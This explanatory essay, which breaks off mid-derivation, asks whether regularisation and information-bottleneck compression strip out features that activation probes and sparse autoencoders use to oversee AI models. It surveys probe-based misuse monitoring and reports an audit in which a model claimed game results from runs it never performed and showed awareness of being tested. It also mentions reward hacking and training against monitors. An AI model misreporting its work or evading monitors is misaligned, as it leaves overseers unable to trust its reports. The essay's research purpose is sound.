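# Does regularisation remove the features that interpretability and oversight depend on?

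## What are regularisation, learned features and the tools that read them?

Regularisation is anything added to a neural network's training that favours simpler solutions. Engineers use it mainly so that the network does well on new data instead of memorising its training examples. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model arrives at its outputs, and oversight staff, who watch a model for misuse or misbehaviour, both rely on the network's internal numbers. Regularisation changes those numbers, and a simpler solution may contain less of what these people are looking for.

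### Representations, features and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Training starts with random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A language model is first trained to predict text, so its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next.

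The numbers that a layer outputs are its activations. The vector of activations for one input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. A feature is a property of the input that the representation encodes, often as a direction in activation space. If **w** is the direction for "this text is in French" and **x** is the representation, the dot product **w**·**x** is large for French text and small for other text. A language model has one representation per token at each layer, and its input at any token is all the text so far, including what the model has written. A feature can therefore be a property of the model's own writing, such as "this passage reports a test that nobody ran".

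Features do not line up neatly with single activations. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) states the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons. They can do this by storing features in overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two dimensions can hold three features whose directions point 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, its own direction gives a reading of 1 and the other two give −0.5, which a nonlinear step can cut to zero. When two are active together at that strength, each reads only 0.5. The arrangement works well as long as the features seldom occur together, but the layer is hard to read by eye because every activation takes part in several features.

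### What regularisation does to the weights

The commonest form is weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero at each training step. Write θ for a weight, g for the gradient of the loss with respect to it, η for the step size and λ for the strength of the decay. Then each step is

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg.

A weight that doesn't affect the loss has a gradient of zero, so weight decay only shrinks it. With ηλ at one ten-thousandth, about 37% of the weight remains after 10,000 steps and almost nothing after 100,000. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding an L2 penalty, (λ/2)Σθ², to the loss. The two differ under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, because Adam rescales the penalty too. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that weight decay regularises in different ways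 depending on the optimiser and the architecture. In some settings it raised the effective learning rate; in others it made the output less sensitive to small changes in the input, or reduced the damping in optimisers that use second-order information. So nobody can predict from the formula alone which features a given network will lose.

An L1 penalty adds λΣ|θ| to the loss. An L2 penalty pulls a weight toward zero in proportion to its size, so the pull weakens as the weight shrinks. The L1 pull stays constant, so many weights end at exactly zero. In a toy example, let one weight w control how strongly a layer passes on a feature, and let the task loss be (a/2)(w − 1)², where a measures how much the feature helps. With an L2 penalty of (λ/2)w², the best value is w = a/(a + λ). With an L1 penalty of λ|w|, it is 1 − λ/a, or zero if a is smaller than λ. When a = λ, the best weight is 1/2 under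 L2 and zero under L1. Engineers can also put an L1 penalty on activations, which leaves only a few of them active for any one input.

When developers fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning (training on a score for whole answers), they often penalise its distance from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before. They minimise

−(average reward) + β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the new and the reference model give to each possible answer, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models answer alike. "Simple" here means close to the starting point. The penalty applies to outputs only, and two models can give the same answers from quite different representations.

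Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step, so the network cannot rely on any single one. The information bottleneck (IB), a related but more theoretical approach, is an objective that rewards keeping information about the target and penalises keeping any other information about the input.

The word "compression" has two meanings in this literature. Representation compression reduces how much information a representation carries about its input. Model compression reduces the memory or computation needed to run a trained model, by pruning (setting weights to zero) or by storing the weights at lower precision. Either can happen without the other. A full-size network can map every input to the same point, and a network with half its weights pruned may still distinguish all the inputs it distinguished before.

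### Reading activations

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect texts with and without the property, run them through the model, save the activations at some layer, and fit the classifier to the labels. The linear version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use as a baseline multiplies each token's activation vector **x**ⱼ by a learned direction **w** and averages over the n tokens of the prompt:

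score = (1/n) Σⱼ **w**·**x**ⱼ.

The probe adds a constant to the score and applies the logistic function to get a number between 0 and 1, then raises an alarm if that number passes a chosen threshold. This doesn't change the model. It is harder to establish what a successful probe proves about the model, because some of the success may come from what the classifier itself learned.

Unlike a probe, which finds only what its builder had labels for, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the standard form that Gupte and colleagues describe, an encoder turns a representation of d numbers into a much longer list of m numbers, nearly all zero, and a decoder adds up the matching dictionary directions to rebuild the original. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Researchers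 look at the texts on which a latent is active and give it a name, such as "legal language", but the latent may not match a feature of the model. SAE training keeps the list sparse through regularisation, often an L1 penalty, which acts on the SAE and does not change the model.

People also combine the two tools by training a probe on SAE latents instead of raw activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that this beat probing raw activations, and recommended it when computing power at run time is limited.

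### Monitoring in use

Google now runs probes on user-facing versions of Gemini to detect misuse. These probes draw on findings by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheaper to run than the alternative, a text monitor, since they reuse activations that the monitored model has already computed. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) defines a text monitor as a second language model that reads the text going into and out of the first. Google DeepMind's best probes did about as well as a Gemini model prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of prompts that the probe could not classify confidently to Gemini 2.5 Flash brought the error below that of either method alone,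 though the error bars were wide.

Their probes also did badly on long prompts when trained on short ones, and determined attackers who adapted to the probes still succeeded at about the same rate.

Other developers use similar designs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) pairs linear probes with separate classifier models and reports that the probes seem to pick up signals the classifiers do not. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system the company uses to monitor its own internal traffic. Activation probes are "Layer 0" of that system, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

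Auditors also use internal readouts before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a single activation vector into a description in words. In one test conversation, an early snapshot of the model supported a lonely user well over many simulated months. Neither the prompts nor the replies mentioned graders, but the readouts described the exchange as, among other things, a "reward-model scoring example". In a coding session, the model could not run code but reported that one version of a game strategy had won "in my runs". The readouts at those tokens described an experiment that had never taken place.

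Such descriptions can be wrong. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, warns that a related tool may confabulate, and says the auditors gave weight to a concept only when it recurred across positions. Still, Anthropic increasingly relies on this kind of evidence. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) quotes the card for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that internal readouts tied awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

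### The worry as an argument

The case for concern has three steps.

1. Regularisation keeps what lowers the training loss and puts pressure on the rest.
2. Overseers may need information that does not lower the training loss.
3. So regularisation may remove information that overseers need.

The claim about what regularisation keeps is exact for the information bottleneck, which penalises information directly, but only roughly true for the other methods. Weight decay penalises large weights, so a useless feature that passes through a layer on weights the network needs anyway adds nothing to the penalty and may stay permanently. The toy calculation above shows the reverse case, in which a penalty weakens or deletes a useful feature because it does not help enough. Information bottleneck theory tests the claim mathematically. Experiments that train the same network with more and less weight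 decay test it in practice, as do studies of classifiers whose representations lose the differences between members of a class.

The monitoring examples show that overseers want information missing from the model's visible output, but not that this information is useless to the model, so training may still reward it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task), and probes that detect it. If the model uses that signal to carry out the exploit, the signal raises the reward, and regularisation isn't particularly likely to remove it. The same is true of a representation of hidden graders. The loss also matters. Training a model to predict text from the whole internet rewards knowledge of almost everything that affects what people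 write next, including whether a speaker is making things up. A reward model that only has to pick the better of two answers needs far less knowledge. The loss of features that overseers need should therefore be a greater worry when the objective is narrow and the penalty is strong. Monitoring evidence is relevant to that worry only if someone also shows that the model could do the task without the feature.

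Researchers can test the conclusion more directly by looking for the same feature in one model before and after fine-tuning, pruning or quantisation (storing weights at lower precision), or in two reward models, one trained with a bottleneck and one without. They look for the feature with probes and SAEs, so every such result depends on how accurate those tools are.

Training a model directly against a monitor is a different pressure from regularisation, because it rewards whatever escapes the monitor, simple or not.

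### Four ways for a feature to vanish

When a monitor stops detecting a feature it used to detect, any of four things may have happened to the feature. Suppose a network sorts product reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and at some layer the second number of its representation is +1 for reviews in French and −1 for reviews in English. Engineers then retrain the network with stronger regularisation.

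The feature is *removed* if that number is now 0 for every review and nothing else in the representation varies with the language. No tool can then recover the language from this layer. Removal applies only to a particular representation, because an earlier layer may still encode the language and the text of the review still shows it.

The feature is *weakened* if the number is now +0.01 or −0.01, while the length of the review shifts the same number up or down by as much as 0.5. The number still encodes the language, but a probe needs many more examples to detect it, and an alarm with a threshold set for the old scale never goes off.

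The feature is *re-encoded* if the network now represents the language with two numbers that have the same sign for French and opposite signs for English. If all four sign patterns are equally common, the best linear probe classifies three in four reviews correctly, while a probe that multiplies the two numbers classifies them all correctly. In a much milder case, the feature moves to a new direction, so the old probe fails, but a new linear probe trained on fresh activations works as well as the old one did.

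Lastly, the feature is *missed* if the second number is still +1 or −1 but the researcher searches with an SAE whose dictionary has no latent for language. The Gemini probes that failed on long prompts are a real example of a missed feature. They averaged over thousands of harmless tokens, which hid the few harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy from the same model's activations by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average.

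The remedy depends on what happened to the feature. If the tool missed it, a better tool finds it. If the network re-encoded it, retraining the probe recovers it, though the new probe may need to be nonlinear. If the feature was weakened, the probe needs more data and a new threshold. The overseer has to look elsewhere in the network, or ask the engineers to train it differently, only if the feature was removed. A failed probe alone does not show which of these has happened.

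## What does information bottleneck theory say a network will discard?

The information bottleneck (IB) directly penalises the information in a representation, so in simple cases we can calculate which features the representation will keep. The theory is easy to misapply, though, because most networks are trained on a different objective, and much of the research is about whether ordinary training has the same effect.

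### Mutual information

The entropy H(X) is the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to find out the value of X: 1 bit for a fair coin, 12 bits for a pick from 4,096 equally likely inputs. The mutual information between an input X and a representation T is the drop in that uncertainty for someone who sees T:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [p(x,t) / (p(x)p(t))].

It is zero when X and T are independent, and it equals H(X) when T identifies the input exactly.

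*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) builds its analysis on two facts about mutual information. First, rewriting T in any reversible way, such as by rotating or rescaling it, leaves the mutual information unchanged, so a feature that a layer has only re-encoded counts as fully present, however hard it is to read. Second, computation cannot add information (the data-processing inequality). If T depends on the target Y only through X, then I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), and each layer in a simple chain holds at most as much information as the layer before it. A feature that one layer removes is therefore lost to every later layer, unless some connection bypasses that layer.

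### The bottleneck objective

A representation T of an input X is sufficient for a target Y if it keeps everything X reveals about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). The input itself is always sufficient. A sufficient representation is minimal if it can be computed from any other sufficient one, and it therefore carries the least information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's test problem, for example, has 4,096 input patterns, but the label depends only on which of 64 groups a pattern belongs to. A minimal sufficient representation keeps the group number, which takes at most 6 bits, and discards which member of the group the input was.

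Exact minimal representations exist only for special distributions. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek relaxed the requirement in *The information bottleneck method*, which dates from 1999. They choose T to minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The number β is an exchange rate. An extra bit about the input is worth keeping if it brings more than 1/β bits about the target, so a small β compresses hard and a large β compresses gently. (Several of the papers below put the multiplier on I(X;T) instead. Their values appear here converted to this form.)

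### An example with two bits

Let the input X consist of two independent fair coin flips, A and B. The target Y always shows A. In a random fraction q of cases it shows B as well, and otherwise there is a blank in B's place. Because the flips are independent, the information in T about the input splits into two parts:

I(X;T) = I(T;A) + I(T;B|A),

where I(T;B|A) is what T tells about B to someone who already knows A. The information about the target splits the same way, except that B counts only when it is visible:

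I(T;Y) = I(T;A) + q I(T;B|A).

Putting both into the objective gives

(1 − β) I(T;A) + (1 − βq) I(T;B|A).

Each information term lies between 0 and 1 bit, so the objective is lowest when terms with negative coefficients are 1 and terms with positive coefficients are 0. The representation therefore keeps A if β exceeds 1, and keeps B only if β exceeds 1/q. If the target shows B in one case in a hundred, the threshold for B is 100. At β = 50, storing B adds 1 bit to the objective and subtracts only 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, so the best representation drops B, even though B would improve the prediction in 1% of cases. At β = 200, storing B subtracts 2 bits, so the representation keeps it.

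Whether the representation keeps B depends only on q and β, not on what B means. B might mark whether a coding agent's report describes a test that nobody ran, and an overseer might care about that more than anything else in the input. But if q is zero, keeping B does not improve the objective at any value of β.

The bits in this example are independent, but real features rarely are. Suppose an overseer wants a third property, C, that is not part of the target but agrees with A nine times in ten. A representation that keeps only A still carries about 0.53 bits about C, and someone who reads A as if it were C will be right 90% of the time. They will be wrong whenever A and C differ, and those may well be the cases that matter for oversight.

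Tightening the bottleneck weakens a continuous feature before removing it, whereas it removes the coin flip B all at once. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) covers the case where input and target are jointly Gaussian. The optimal representation is then a noisy linear projection of the input onto certain directions. Each direction enters the representation at a critical value β = 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the share of that direction's variance that the target leaves unexplained. The explained share, 1 − λ, corresponds to q. In the paper's example, λ is 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for four directions, which gives thresholds of about 1.1, 2, 3.3 and 10. As β rises past a direction's threshold, the representation gradually holds more information about that direction. At β = 11 it holds about 3.2 bits on the best-explained direction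 and only 0.08 bits on the worst.

### Class labels and next tokens

The two-bit example has separate thresholds only because the target is noisy, showing B in some cases and not in others. In many classification problems, each input has exactly one correct label. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that an exact copy of the label is then the best representation for every β above 1. Even the lightest penalty therefore favours removing every difference between inputs of the same class. Heavier penalties favour the same representation until β falls below 1, where the best representation is a constant. They also showed that the result holds approximately when the label is almost a function of the input.

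Kolchinsky and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with a network that passed each image through two noisy hidden units. Without a penalty, those units held about 11.5 bits (8 nats) of information about the image. As soon as the penalty rose above zero, this fell to about the entropy of the label, which is 3.3 bits for ten equally common digits, and the encodings of each digit shrank into a compact cluster. Total collapse came at a β of about 2.2 instead of 1, which they attributed to practical details of the optimisation.

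Reaching intermediate amounts of compression required penalising the square of I(X;T). The network then merged whole digits into groups that weren't meaningful. One run gave 1 and 7 a cluster each and put the other eight digits together, and further runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently. Even an auditor who knew the exact objective and penalty couldn't have told from them which distinctions a given network had lost.

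Text is a much richer target than a digit label. A property that only occasionally changes the next token, such as whether a speaker is making things up, corresponds to a small but nonzero q in the two-bit example.

The weight given to compression also differs. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that training with the usual cross-entropy loss (which penalises a network for giving the correct answer a low probability) includes no explicit reward for compression. In the terms used here, β is infinite. The objective then favours keeping any information ever needed to predict the target, but gives no reason to keep or discard the rest. A real network's limited size and training time also put some pressure on it to discard information, but nobody sets the strength of that pressure as a number.

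A developer who wants compression has to add it to the training objective, but computing I(X;T) exactly for a large network is intractable. The usual substitute is the variational information bottleneck, which Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2016. The encoder maps each input to a probability distribution over representations instead of a single point, and the loss is the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the KL divergence between that distribution and a fixed reference distribution. The penalty is an upper bound on I(X;T), so reducing it limits that information. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe a test on MNIST with a two-dimensional bottleneck. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the network still misclassified only 3.44% of test images, but the distributions for images of the same digit were so wide that it would be hard to infer which image had produced a given representation. Some reward models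 are trained with objectives of this kind.

### Does ordinary training compress?

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued in 2017 that a network needs no such penalty, because training compresses by itself. They trained small fully connected networks on the 4,096 patterns without explicit regularisation, using layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The activation function was tanh, which squashes values into the range −1 to 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and counted which inputs landed in the same bins. They repeated the procedure for 50 random initialisations.

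Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw the layers gain information about the label for a few hundred passes through the data, then lose information about the input for most of the remaining thousands. The change came roughly when the training error became small and the random variation in the gradients exceeded their average. They proposed that the weights then drift almost at random among solutions with low error, and that this drift pushes the network towards solutions that retain as little information about the input as possible. They thought the effect largely explained why deep networks don't overfit. If they were right, overseers would have reason to worry about any long training run, even one without regularisation.

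When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also reduced their information about the label, which they needed for the task.

Saxe and colleagues responded in 2018 with counterexamples, which Goldfeld and Polyanskiy recount. They trained the same network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero and leave positive values unchanged. It performed about as well but showed no compression except in its last layer, which still used a squashing function. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in a larger network trained on MNIST. They attributed the compression to saturation, in which growing weights push tanh activations to the ends of their range, where many different inputs fall into the same bin.

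They also found that compression and generalisation, meaning performance on new data, don't always occur together. A linear network generalised well without compressing, and another that overfitted badly had the same information curve. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data overfitted but still compressed. The randomness of the gradients had little effect, since computing each step from the whole dataset left the curves almost unchanged.

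Part of this disagreement came from the measuring method. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that Saxe and colleagues had used one set of equal bins for all ReLU activations, from zero to the largest value any unit reached. The largest activation can differ a hundredfold between layers and between stages of training, so in some layers every value fell into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues chose new bins for each layer at each stage, so that every bin held the same number of distinct values. With this method, some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, depending only on their random initial weights, and the average over 50 networks showed almost no compression. Networks with several other activation functions that do not saturate at both ends did compress on average.

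Their result on regularisation bears more directly on oversight. Adding an L2 penalty on the weights made ReLU networks compress strongly. Even the smallest penalty they tried had a visible effect, and the effect was greater in layers nearer the input. As the penalty grew, all the layers moved towards holding the same amount of information. The bins scale with the activations, so shrinking every activation uniformly would not have registered as compression, and the penalty must have done more than that. The regularised networks also kept improving on test data where the unregularised ones began to overfit. Across networks, though, only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

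Later work has not produced a general rule. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) reports compression in modern convolutional networks with ReLU-type activations, measured with trained decoders instead of bins. It also discusses invertible networks that Jacobsen and colleagues built in 2018, which classify images without discarding any information before the final step. According to *The learning phases in NN* (2022), a review by Geiger concluded that compression is more likely to be absent than present, and Lorenzen and colleagues saw it consistently only in the output layer. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that ReLU networks can compress when the input mixes relevant and irrelevant information, as most natural inputs do.

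### What the estimates measured

A deeper problem with all the early measurements is that the quantity they claimed to track, I(X;T), cannot change in an ordinary network. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a network with fixed weights is a deterministic function. With tanh activations and almost any weights, two different inputs always produce different representations, even if the inputs differ only in the tenth decimal place, so the representation identifies the input exactly. I(X;T) is therefore 12 bits at every layer throughout training for 4,096 equally likely patterns, and infinite for continuous inputs.

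The binning caused the curves to rise and fall. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the estimate with bins of width 0.0001, nearly all the curves were flat at 12 bits.

But something in the networks was changing. To find out what, they built networks that add a small amount of random noise to the output of every hidden unit, both in training and in use. The noise blurs nearby representations together, which makes the mutual information I(X;T) meaningful, because it is now finite and depends on how far apart the network places its inputs. These networks did compress, and the compression came from clustering, as inputs of the same class moved closer together until the noise covered the differences between them.

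Their smallest example is a single tanh unit with four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only the last belongs to the second class. When the four outputs are far enough apart to be distinguished despite the noise, the unit carries 2 bits of information about the input. Training then pushes the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 towards the lower end of the tanh range, one after another. Once these three have merged, the unit carries only the 0.81 bits that identify the class.

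Clustering is a matter of degree. A noise-free network that "compresses" its inputs by clustering them weakens the within-class features without removing them, and a sufficiently sensitive probe could in principle amplify the small differences that remain. Rounding limits how small those differences can get before they disappear. Chelombiev and colleagues note that activations near saturation are often identical even as 64-bit numbers, and at that point the feature is gone. Large models usually run at much lower precision, so they reach this limit sooner.

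Goldfeld and colleagues also found a regulariser with the opposite effect to the L2 penalty. After each training step they nudged every weight matrix W towards having perpendicular rows of length one:

W ← W − α(WWᵀ − I)W.

The constraint kept most units away from saturation. The clusters did not form and the compression disappeared, while test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without it. The effect of regularisation on within-class information therefore depends on which solutions are simple under the particular penalty.

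A more realistic network, a convolutional one trained on MNIST with dropout, lost hardly anything. The signs of its units alone were enough to tell nearly all 10,000 validation images apart, at every layer measured and throughout training. Images of the same digit still clustered together in the later layers. A classifier can therefore organise its representations around the label and retain enough detail to identify individual images.

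Mutual information is very hard to measure in a large network. Goldfeld and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed for a good estimate in their noisy networks grows exponentially with the number of units in the layer. For their toy network, with layers of at most 12 units, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples, though they found 4 million to be enough in practice. Layers in language models have thousands of dimensions, so any estimate for such a model relies on a simplification, and how informative it is depends on what the simplification leaves out.

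### Does good generalisation require compression?

The experiments above and the theory both count against the idea that a network must discard irrelevant information to work on new data. If it had to, better models would inevitably be harder to oversee.

An earlier conjecture held that the gap between training error and test error is at most about √(2^I(X;T) / 2n), where n is the number of training examples. With 20 bits of information in the representation, the numerator is over a million. The conjecture also fails when the encoder, the part of the network that computes T, learns from the same data. An encoder that has memorised the label of every training example and guesses on everything else may output only a single bit, so I(X;T) is tiny, but it generalises very badly.

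Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a bound that covers this case. Leaving out constants and minor terms, the gap is at most of the order of

√( [I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)] / n ).

Here I(X;T|Y) is the information that T contains about the input beyond what the label gives, and I(φ;S) is the information that the encoder φ contains about its training set S. The memorising encoder has a low I(X;T|Y) and a very high I(φ;S). The reverse can be true of a large pretrained encoder that barely changes when trained on a new dataset, because T can keep a lot of detail unrelated to the label while φ contains little information about the new examples.

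The bound gives developers a reason to compress but does not require them to. It is an upper limit on generalisation error, so a network whose representation is full of irrelevant detail may still generalise well, and more data lowers the limit whatever the representation contains. Kawaguchi and colleagues say that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error, but not the only way or a necessary one.

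### Language models

Until recently, nearly all of this evidence came from small classifiers. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the two phases in language models, using published intermediate checkpoints of the open OLMo2 family. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models first gained information about both the input and the upcoming text. Around the time the loss levelled off, they slowly began to lose information about the input and moved towards the bound, where every bit kept about the input is also a bit about the upcoming text. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase but then oscillated and drifted away from the bound. Across 47 open models, those nearer the bound tended to do better on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.

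To make this computable, Conklin and colleagues scaled each representation to length one, measured how strongly it matched each of 100 random reference directions, and averaged the results over tokens and layers. A distribution over 100 directions has an entropy of at most 6.6 bits, far less information than a language model's representation can hold, and the scaling removes any information in the vector's length. A feature stored faintly in one direction out of thousands would hardly affect the estimate. They do not claim to estimate the true entropy, only a figure for comparing models on the same data. Their bound is also simplified and looser than the exact IB limit.

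In this study, "the input" means the current token, or at most that token and the few before it, because longer contexts are too rare to count. In larger models, a smaller share of the information was about the identity of single tokens and a larger share was about tokens in context. This pattern was also associated with better benchmark scores. It suggests that large models mostly discard surface detail late in training. Most features that overseers look for, such as deception or awareness of a test, are properties of context, so this kind of forgetting does not particularly threaten them. However, the study did not measure any such feature, so it does not show that they are safe.

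It did measure one property closer to oversight: whether human raters had preferred or rejected a given answer. The Llama models and Gemma 3 held more information about this after post-training than before, though earlier Gemma models showed no clear pattern. The total amount of information about the input hardly changed, so post-training seems to change which information a model's representations hold more than how much they hold.

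*Reasoning as Compression* (2026) applies a conditional IB objective directly to a language model, with Z as the reasoning text the model writes before answering. It rewards I(Y;Z|X), the information that the reasoning adds about the answer beyond what the question already provides. The exact objective is intractable, so training again uses approximations. The compression penalty applies to text that overseers can read, and a sentence that would help them but adds no information about the answer earns no reward.

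The design of language models hinders compression inside the network. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees convergence to an optimal bottleneck, that even late layers hold very rich information, and that residual connections tend to inhibit compression. With a residual connection, a layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. A feature that an early layer adds therefore remains available unless a later layer cancels it or obscures it with other signals.

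## When does weight decay remove a feature?

Weight decay penalises the size of weights, whereas the information bottleneck penalises information, so weight decay affects a feature only through the weights that carry it. In the simplest case, a short calculation shows exactly when the penalty is large enough to remove the feature.

### A threshold for one feature

Suppose a layer stores a single feature x by multiplying it by a weight w, and the next layer reads it back by multiplying by the same w. (Engineers call such a weight tied.) The network then recovers w²x where it should have x. The error is x(1 − w²), and its average square is m(1 − w²)², where m is the mean of x². Let I be the feature's importance, meaning how heavily the training loss counts errors in it. With weight decay written as an L2 penalty, the whole loss is

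I·m(1 − w²)² + λw².

To find the minimum, write u for w², which cannot be negative. The loss is now Im(1 − u)² + λu, and its slope, −2Im(1 − u) + λ, is zero at u = 1 − λ/(2Im). If that value is negative, the loss rises all the way from u = 0, so the best choice is zero. The optimum is therefore

w² = max(0, 1 − λ/(2Im)).

The network drops the feature entirely when Im is at most λ/2. With λ = 0.02, weight decay reduces w² to 0.9 for a feature with an Im of 0.1, to 0.5 for one with an Im of 0.02, and to 0 for one with an Im of 0.005.

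m depends on how often and how strongly the feature occurs. A feature that equals 1 in one input out of 200, and 0 otherwise, has an m of 0.005. At λ = 0.02, weight decay removes this feature unless its importance exceeds 2.

As with the information bottleneck, the feature's usefulness to an overseer appears nowhere in the formula.

An L2 penalty can remove a feature that passes through two weights, whereas the earlier calculation with a single weight gave a/(a + λ), which never reaches zero. Near w = 0, storing a little of the feature lowers the error by about 2Im·w² and adds λw² to the penalty. Both amounts grow as w², so if λ is larger than 2Im, any small step away from zero raises the total loss. Equivalently, λw² is an L1 penalty on u = w², the strength with which the feature gets through both layers.

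In *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) compared two weight penalties in linear networks trained to reproduce their input. Penalising the product of the two layers' weights shrank every direction in the network's reconstruction of the data but removed none. When they penalised each layer separately, as weight decay does, the directions along which the data varied too little went to exactly zero.

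The example has one feature, one weight and two layers. Real features share weights, pass through many layers and interfere with one another, and each of these can change the threshold or eliminate it.

### Shared weights

Kunin and colleagues' general result is about the principal directions of the data, the uncorrelated axes along which it varies. These may not match the features a person would name.

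Suppose two features each have a mean of zero, a mean square of 0.02 and an importance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Their principal directions are their sum and their difference (each divided by √2), with mean squares of 0.032 and 0.008. At λ = 0.02 the threshold is 0.01, so the best network keeps the sum at a strength of 0.69 and drops the difference. Without the correlation, it would keep both features at a strength of 0.5.

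A probe for either feature still works fairly well on this layer, and its output has a correlation of about 0.89 with the feature's true value. But both probes measure the same quantity, and no tool can recover from this layer how the features differed. If one feature is "the agent reports that the tests passed" and the other is "the tests passed", an overseer needs to know when the two differ.

Normalisation changes the calculation more drastically, because it removes the threshold for some weights. Many networks rescale a layer's output to a standard size, so halving all the weights that feed into the rescaling does not change the result. The network can then shrink those weights by any amount without increasing the error, and the penalty no longer favours one solution over another. Weight decay still affects training by controlling the effective learning rate, as Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero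 (2024) recount in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*.

The formula also describes the end of a long training run. A short run, such as most fine-tuning, may stop well before the weights reach their optimum.

### Deeper networks

*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) solved the same kind of problem for linear networks of any depth, assuming that the principal directions of the inputs line up with those of the task. With one hidden layer, as in the example above, the strength of each direction falls smoothly as the penalty grows and reaches zero at that direction's own threshold. With more hidden layers, it drops to zero abruptly.

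Suppose a feature passes through three equal weights, each with its own penalty μw², and comes out at strength w³. According to the formulas of Ladewig and colleagues, the best strength falls gradually from 1 to 0.5 as μ rises to about 0.40·Im, then drops to zero. With two weights, the best strength at that penalty would still be 0.6, and it would not reach zero until μ equalled Im. For a large number of layers n, the threshold is roughly Im/n, so a penalty that is harmless in a shallow network may remove the same feature from a deep one.

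Depth also makes the outcome depend on the starting point. A signal that passes through three small weights has almost no effect on the error, so zero is stable at any positive penalty. Without training noise, a feature that starts close enough to zero stays there, and lowering the penalty may not bring back a lost feature. A feature that the network has already learned can persist until μ reaches about 0.47·Im.

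These formulas are for linear networks. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) reports the same pattern in networks with tanh activations, where the transition is smooth with one hidden layer and abrupt with two. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states that the linear theory applies to non-linear networks only near the transition point.

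*Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner, 2025) gives an example of these jumps in image classifiers. The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on the MNIST digits, then raised the L2 penalty in small steps, training to convergence at each one. The error rose in five main jumps, and at each jump the network gained or lost the ability to recognise particular digits. The error curves of networks from three different starting points overlapped exactly.

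The losses were noticeable in these classifiers' accuracy. But a feature that the task hardly needs has a small Im, so it should vanish at a lower penalty, and accuracy would barely change.

### More features than dimensions

The single-feature example also leaves out competition for space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small network to study it. The input is a list of n invented features, each of which is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list into a representation with fewer dimensions, h = Wx. The same matrix reads the features back:

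x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The loss weights the squared error in each feature by that feature's importance Iᵢ. Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction in which the layer stores feature i. Its length is about 1 if the layer stores the feature fully and about 0 if the layer drops it.

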